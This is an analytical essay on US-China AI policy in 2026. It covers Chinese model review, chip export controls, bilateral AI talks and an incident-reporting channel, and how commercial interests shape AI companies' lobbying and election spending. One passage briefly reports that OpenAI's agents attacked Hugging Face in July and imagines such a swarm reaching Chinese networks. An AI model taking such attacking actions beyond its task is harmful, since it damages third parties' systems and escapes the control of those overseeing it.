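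Lawfare concludes that pre-release review can coexist with a fast-moving industry. The Chinese models that came within about six months of the American frontier in 2026 support that conclusion, though the number of filings does not show how long or strict each review was.

China's rules require an assessment of a chatbot because of its possible influence on the public, whereas American testing proposals are mainly about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Chinese rules don't cover research or internal use, so a developer could train a dangerous model and use it privately without an assessment. A developer that only posted a model's weights for others to download might not count as providing a service.

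The rules may be getting stricter. *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) reported in July that the United States and China were both tightening control of frontier models, with governments seeking a say in when companies release them, who may use them and which abilities to restrict. This shows the direction of Chinese policy, but not that China requires tests for biological or cyber dangers.

Chinese developers have also made voluntary promises. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, alongside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a domestic set of commitments, in which they promised to attack their own models to find weaknesses. As of 2025, however, few leading Chinese developers had published results of safety evaluations.

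The claim that testing would bind only Americans is therefore wrong about government review in general, though probably still right about compulsory tests for the most dangerous abilities. An American law could require those tests of Chinese companies that sell their models in the United States, as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed, but it could not stop people elsewhere from using an untested Chinese model.

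### How Beijing has responded

The Chinese government objects to the chip bills on trade grounds, saying they "would severely undermine the international economic and trade order" and disrupt the supply of semiconductors, Roll Call reports.

In his September essay, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down and for eventual coordination with China, while asking Washington to keep chips and chipmaking machines from Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry took this as more evidence that America wants to dominate AI, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). The state-run *Global Times* quoted Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, who objected that Amodei wants China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead.

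Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai had made a related criticism in June, in *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). They note that Amodei proposed banning the use of fully autonomous weapons only inside the United States, and argue that a framework really aimed at human safety would apply the ban everywhere. They also object that he ties technical standards to a coalition of democracies, which excludes China.

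State media have a motive to discredit anyone who wants to restrict Chinese companies, but Xiang has identified a real difficulty. A country that agrees to slow down while it is behind accepts the other country's lead for as long as the agreement lasts. Amodei has not resolved this. In November he again called for coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", but did not say what China would receive in return.

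### The talks of 2026

The U.S. and Chinese governments began to talk about AI anyway. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a dialogue when they met in China in May (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026), and the first round took place in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Roytburg notes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) that Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails at the time.

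*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange in November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) prints both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026).

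A US-China channel for reporting AI incidents could have been useful in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. If a similar swarm of agents reached Chinese networks, Washington could explain that it was an accident before Beijing took it for a deliberate attack. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. By mid-November, public statements had not specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

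Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen that month. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and that China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

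Chip controls did not prevent these contacts. The September round went ahead after the chip bills had advanced in the Senate and Beijing had objected to them. The presidents also discussed AI in the same month that Washington restricted chip exports to Southeast Asia and the renting of chips to Chinese companies. Trump had made a concession five months before the May summit by approving H200 sales, but this was probably not Beijing's main reason for talking, because Beijing discouraged its companies from buying the chip.

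There is less evidence that the controls helped. They could give Washington something to offer in return for safety commitments, and the way the governments organised the talks makes this possible. Scholars at Fudan University, citing Reuters, wrote in May that trade negotiators were mainly coordinating the AI agenda and that they expected the dialogue to cover export controls and model governance together. The same arrangement could also let a dispute over chips or tariffs stall safety work. The September announcements promised only an exchange of views and a channel, so neither had happened yet.

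An agreement to slow down would require much more than a channel for dialogue. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that the United States and China need enough trust to accept mutual verification, and recommends that governments monitor chips and keep the supply chain concentrated. Chip controls work against that concentration if they lead China to build its own supply chain, where outsiders could not easily count the chips. The Institute for Progress (IFP) favours both strict controls and talks. It opposes selling Hopper chips to China, but wants Washington to use the dialogue to draft joint guidelines and prepare for verification.

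In Gan's model, a Chinese shortage of compute makes an agreement easier to enforce. A follower six months behind, with less compute than the leader, would need 12 months to overtake a paused leader by cheating. With equal compute it would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The time a cheater needs also shrinks during the pause, because both countries keep adding chips that it could use. In Gan's main example, monitoring becomes too expensive to sustain the agreement after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to about 32 months, so location checks like those in the Chip Security Act could help an agreement last if China accepted them on its own chips too.

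## How far commercial interest explains the positions

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry influences its own regulation so much that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that established companies often welcome regulation because it can keep out new competitors. An industry can also capture policy by keeping rules weak. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei and colleagues, is based on interviews with 17 AI policy specialists, who worried mainly that companies would obtain too little regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen of them said companies gain influence by shaping which problems officials discuss. These are expert opinions rather than measurements of influence, and they predate the lobbying of 2026.

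### The charges against each side

Critics accuse closed-model developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI of using safety arguments for chip controls and mandatory testing to keep competitors out. These companies sell access to models that nobody else can run. A Chinese open-weight model of similar quality threatens that business because any cloud company can offer it, and competition then pushes the price down towards the cost of the computing. Chip controls would leave Chinese developers with less compute for their next model, and a strict testing law could stop American developers from publishing open-weight models. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that the companies' warnings come "just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial edge".

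American AI developers face real competition from Chinese open-weight models. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) describes Chinese developers as the global default for open-weight AI. Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) cites a British government estimate that the leading open-weight models are only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber abilities. Some Chinese models, such as DeepSeek's V4 Pro, are cheaper to run than comparable American ones on most tests.

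Nvidia is similarly accused of calling exports good for America because it earns money on every chip, and of praising open-weight models because anyone who runs one has to buy or rent chips. Its interest in open models is growing. It has agreed to buy Hugging Face, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Andreessen Horowitz has a similar motive for opposing strict tests, since it owns shares in start-ups that would have to pay for the testing.

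The charge that closed developers are acting out of commercial interest does not easily explain why they disagree. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all compete with cheap Chinese models, yet only Anthropic has campaigned steadily for tighter chip controls, and OpenAI signed the open-weights letter. The charge also explains support for testing less well than support for chip controls. An American testing law would delay American closed models while Chinese developers kept publishing theirs abroad, which would help the cheapest competitors. The charge better explains support for Hassabis's plan, which would eventually keep untested Chinese models off the American market, and for the law against distillation that Anthropic wants, which would directly protect Anthropic's product.

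### What the companies stand to gain or lose

Nvidia now earns almost nothing from selling AI chips to China, and its forecast for next quarter assumes no sales of data-centre computing chips there. Its commercial interest is in future sales. US officials had approved 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, who had asked for 3.4 million. At about $25,000 each, the price of an H100, the approved chips would sell for $22 billion and the full request for $85 billion. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion revenue in its latest reported quarter. At that rate, the two sums are about 5% and 20% of a year's data-centre revenue, though AMD would get some of the money.

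A ban would help American developers by leaving them more chips. If all the approved chips were H200s, they would equal about 4% of the computing power that Epoch AI expected Nvidia to produce in 2026, and the full Chinese order would equal about 15%. At the sales level officials have allowed, getting more chips is therefore a fairly small reason for developers to want a ban.

OpenAI has a larger financial reason not to offend Nvidia. As Stan reports, Nvidia completed a $30 billion investment in OpenAI in February 2026. In August it agreed to be the only chip supplier for a data centre in Ohio that OpenAI will lease, and to guarantee up to $105 billion for the first phase. The guarantee moves some of the financial risk to Nvidia, which makes the project easier to finance. It also gives Nvidia a strong interest in OpenAI's success, since the maximum guarantee is nearly as large as Nvidia's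 quarterly revenue.

Anthropic, too, has taken money from Nvidia, which announced in November 2025 that it would invest up to $10 billion in the company. But Anthropic also uses AI chips designed by Google and Amazon, two of its other investors, so it depends less on Nvidia's goodwill.

| Company | Tighter chip controls | Mandatory testing |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Loses future sales in China, where Huawei gains customers | Little direct cost, but fewer open-weight models could mean fewer chip buyers |
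| Anthropic | Weaker Chinese competitors and slightly more chips | Later releases, but harder tests for open-weight competitors |
| OpenAI | The same gains, at some risk to its relations with Nvidia | Later releases, but harder tests for open-weight competitors |
| Google | Weaker Chinese competitors, but fewer cloud customers if the rules cover renting | Later releases, at a cost it can easily afford |
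| Microsoft and Amazon | More chips for American clouds, but fewer customers if the rules cover renting | A small cost compared with their cloud revenue |
| Meta | Weaker Chinese competitors and more chips | Possibly no right to publish its best models |
| xAI | Weaker Chinese competitors and more chips | Extra cost and delay while it tries to catch up |

### Lobbying and election money

Google spent about $6.5 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, Microsoft about $5 million, Anthropic $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to *Financial Times* figures in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years, while Anthropic nearly tripled its spending and OpenAI nearly doubled it. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent the most of the big technology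 companies in the third quarter, at $5.9 million.

Combined totals are less reliable. A company's own report should already include its payments to outside lobbying firms, so adding those firms' reports counts the money twice. Nvidia reported $4.97 million for 2025, but CBS News gave a total of $10.5 million. Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, could not trace $3.7 million of that total. The government watchdog POGO, in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 23% more than in the second. That implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, which is hard to reconcile with Stan's figures. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $3.17 million and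 that Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia.

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that began in August 2025, supports candidates who favour light regulation and a federal framework that would override stricter state laws. Super PACs are committees that may spend unlimited money on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Federal filings compiled in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* show $80.8 million in donations to the network, including $50 million from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna.

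The network itself claimed in April to have raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Some of the difference may have gone to an affiliated non-profit that does not have to name its donors. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes a complaint alleging that two of the network's committees also hid how they spent money by paying through shell companies.

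Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards and chip controls. Anthropic (2026) says neither gift may be used to influence an election, though a restricted gift can still free other donors' money for that purpose. Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to a linked super PAC, which may spend it on campaigns (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026)). By the end of June, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)).

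The two networks spent $50.7 million on primary elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that $21.3 million of this went to supporting or opposing one New York candidate, Alex Bores, who had sponsored the state's RAISE Act. Groups favouring stronger safeguards had spent nearly $28 million by late June and their opponents $22 million, according to Fortune (2026). These figures do not support the complaint of an AI safety campaigner, quoted by POGO, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

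The AI groups' spending seems to have gained them little in the November midterms. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that most of the money the cryptocurrency and AI industries spent on competitive races backed losing candidates, although her detailed figures are mainly about cryptocurrency.

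Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts to political groups from AI companies, executives and investors. It compares these donors to the oil and drug industries and describes "an open effort to elect candidates who will advance their preferred policies". That description fits Leading the Future, but not Anthropic's two gifts. The study is good evidence of who is trying to influence policy, but not of whether the policies they want are bad.

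### Rules that would cost the companies asking for them

A company's request for a rule that would hurt it is much better evidence of sincerity if the company would lose even after allowing for the rule's effect on its competitors. A rule that costs the company money may cost its competitors more. Suppose a set of tests costs a company $5 million and keeps out a competitor that would have taken 1% of its $50 billion revenue. The company spends $5 million to keep $500 million in revenue.

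Anthropic's November principles come closest to going against their developer's own commercial interest, because their limits on training, internal use and self-improvement would affect the leading developers first, including Anthropic. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) notes that Anthropic has already adopted some of its proposals voluntarily. However, slowing the whole industry could also protect today's leaders from a faster challenger. Chip controls cost Anthropic much less, although it says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

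OpenAI's blueprint would require the company to undergo audits and tests but let it release a model whatever the results, which limits how much the rules could burden it. The later stage of Hassabis's plan, which he proposed in a personal essay, would place a real burden on Google. Musk supported California's SB 1047 in 2024, although it would probably have covered xAI. Microsoft asked for licensing in 2023, but it also supported the GAIN AI Act, as Amazon reportedly did, and that act would have helped both companies get chips.

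Meta and Nvidia mostly oppose the rules that would cost them most. Nvidia's recent support for limits on remote access is an exception, because those limits would reduce demand for its chips by preventing Chinese developers from renting them abroad. But Nvidia offered that support only after Congress had turned against the company.

### Private drafts and public words

Anthropic's private conduct matches its public position on chips, as it left a trade group that was trying to soften the chip bills. On testing, the two clearly differ. When it announced its first gift to Public First Action, Anthropic (2026) said it would support groups that opposed overriding state laws "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards". But its leaked October draft would have replaced three states' laws with what critics considered weaker protection.

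News outlets reported in early 2026 that Anthropic's first gift would pay for election campaigns, and neither Anthropic nor Public First Action mentioned that the gift's terms forbade this. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after a reporter asked whether the gift complied with campaign finance law, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. The silence probably made Public First look like a stronger opponent to Leading the Future.

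OpenAI says that no outside political group represents its views, and Brockman, its president, says his donation to Leading the Future was personal. But *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter, cites a Transformer report that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, helped create the network. OpenAI told Transformer that he has no part in its legal strategy. OpenAI has openly supported the network's main aim, a federal framework that overrides state laws. The two differ on how strict the rules should be. The network was spending $8.2 million against the sponsor of New York's law while OpenAI was endorsing an audit law in Illinois.

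Some OpenAI employees also saw a conflict. In July a group of them said they would give more than $200,000 to a rival super PAC. By then Brockman had told staff that he did not plan to make a promised second gift of $25 million (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

Nvidia's claim that it "always supported" priority for American buyers does not fit its lobbying against the GAIN AI Act. Amazon reportedly supported that bill, but only in private. Google has not made its own view of the chip bills clear, but it belongs to a trade group that fought them. Meta's public and private conduct seem to match, since it openly funds candidates who favour AI development and argues for light rules. There is little evidence of what Microsoft has done in private. In May 2026 Musk reportedly opposed a 90-day federal review, and in July he praised Hassabis's plan. He may have been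 consistent, because that plan would begin with a much shorter review.

This comparison makes Anthropic look worst because its draft bill leaked. Nobody has published a confidential bill from OpenAI, Google or Nvidia, and their private proposals may differ from their public ones as much as Anthropic's do.

### Positions that changed with interests

OpenAI's position on chips has followed politics more closely than its ties to Nvidia. Those ties could explain why it grew quiet about export controls, but not why it reportedly supported action in Congress by November 2026, three months after the Ohio deal, unless Nvidia had less power over OpenAI once the contracts were final. President Trump's approval of chip sales fits the first change, and Nvidia's later loss of political support fits the second. On testing, OpenAI went from supporting licences to supporting voluntary tests when Trump took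 office, then back to supporting required tests as its models became more capable.

Anthropic kept asking for chip controls after Nvidia agreed to invest in it and after Trump approved the H200. Its position on testing grew stricter as it became large enough to pay for tests easily. Commercial interest could explain that shift, but so could the reason Amodei gave, that the danger had become clearer. The June shutdown of Fable 5 gave Anthropic a new reason to fear a government that could block its models. Its October draft then required a court order to block a model, as one option in its June framework had. In November, however, Amodei asked for broader government powers than before.

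Nvidia accepted stricter limits only after it lost its political protection. Musk supported a testing bill while xAI was new and resisted a federal review two years later, though there is too little evidence to say that xAI's growth changed his mind. Meta and Microsoft have been more consistent, but neither company's position has conflicted much with its interests.

| Company | Asks for rules that would cost it | Private conduct matches public words | Kept its position when its interests changed |
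|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes on testing; at little cost on chips | Yes on chips; no on testing | Yes on chips; mixed on testing |
| OpenAI | Partly, since tests could not block a release | Partly | No |
| Nvidia | Rarely, and under pressure | No, on priority for American buyers | No |
| Google | Yes, if Hassabis's essay represents the company | Unclear | Unclear |
| Microsoft | Partly, through its past support for licensing | No known mismatch | Little sign of a conflict |
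| Amazon | No clear case | Unclear | Too little evidence |
| Meta | No | Yes | Little sign of a conflict |
| xAI | Yes, in 2024 | Unclear | Unclear |

### Why an interested company can still be right

A company's motive doesn't make its argument false. Anthropic would gain if Huawei could not replace Nvidia's chips in China, but Huawei's output depends on memory and manufacturing, which outside researchers can estimate. Nvidia would gain if policymakers believed that a chip ban would strengthen Huawei, but that claim may still be true.

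It can also be hard to tell whether a developer's belief came from its commercial interest or led to it. Amodei says he founded Anthropic partly to reduce the risks of AI across the industry. If people who think published weights are dangerous start a company, it will probably keep its weights private and then profit from limits on open models. Zuckerberg's belief in spreading AI widely could likewise have led to Meta's open models.

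Interest matters most when a company asks people to take its word for something. A statement is evidence only if the company would be less likely to make it if it were false:

odds after hearing the claim = odds before × (chance of the claim if true ÷ chance of the claim if false)

Suppose a listener thinks a claim has a 50% chance of being true. If a company that profits from the claim would make it 95% of the time when it is true and 90% of the time when it is false, hearing the company make it raises the probability to only about 51%. A company that the claim hurts might make it 30% of the time when it is true and 5% of the time when it is false, in which case hearing it raises the probability to about 86%.

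Huang's later admission that smuggling had occurred was much stronger evidence than his assurances that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China, which served the company's commercial interest. Anthropic's forecast that America's lead could grow to between 12 and 24 months helps its case for chip controls, so the company's word alone is weak evidence for it. Its admission that the lead was only "at least several months" counts for more, because critics can use such a small gap to argue that the controls have failed.

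Readers don't have to rely as much on trust when a company publishes its evidence, as Anthropic did when it named the other models that could reproduce the flaw in Fable 5. But a company can still mislead by choosing which true facts to publish. Anthropic quotes Chinese executives who complain about chip shortages, and Nvidia emphasises the customers Huawei gains from a ban. Both sets of facts can be accurate, but a reader who hears only one will get the wrong impression of what chip controls do.
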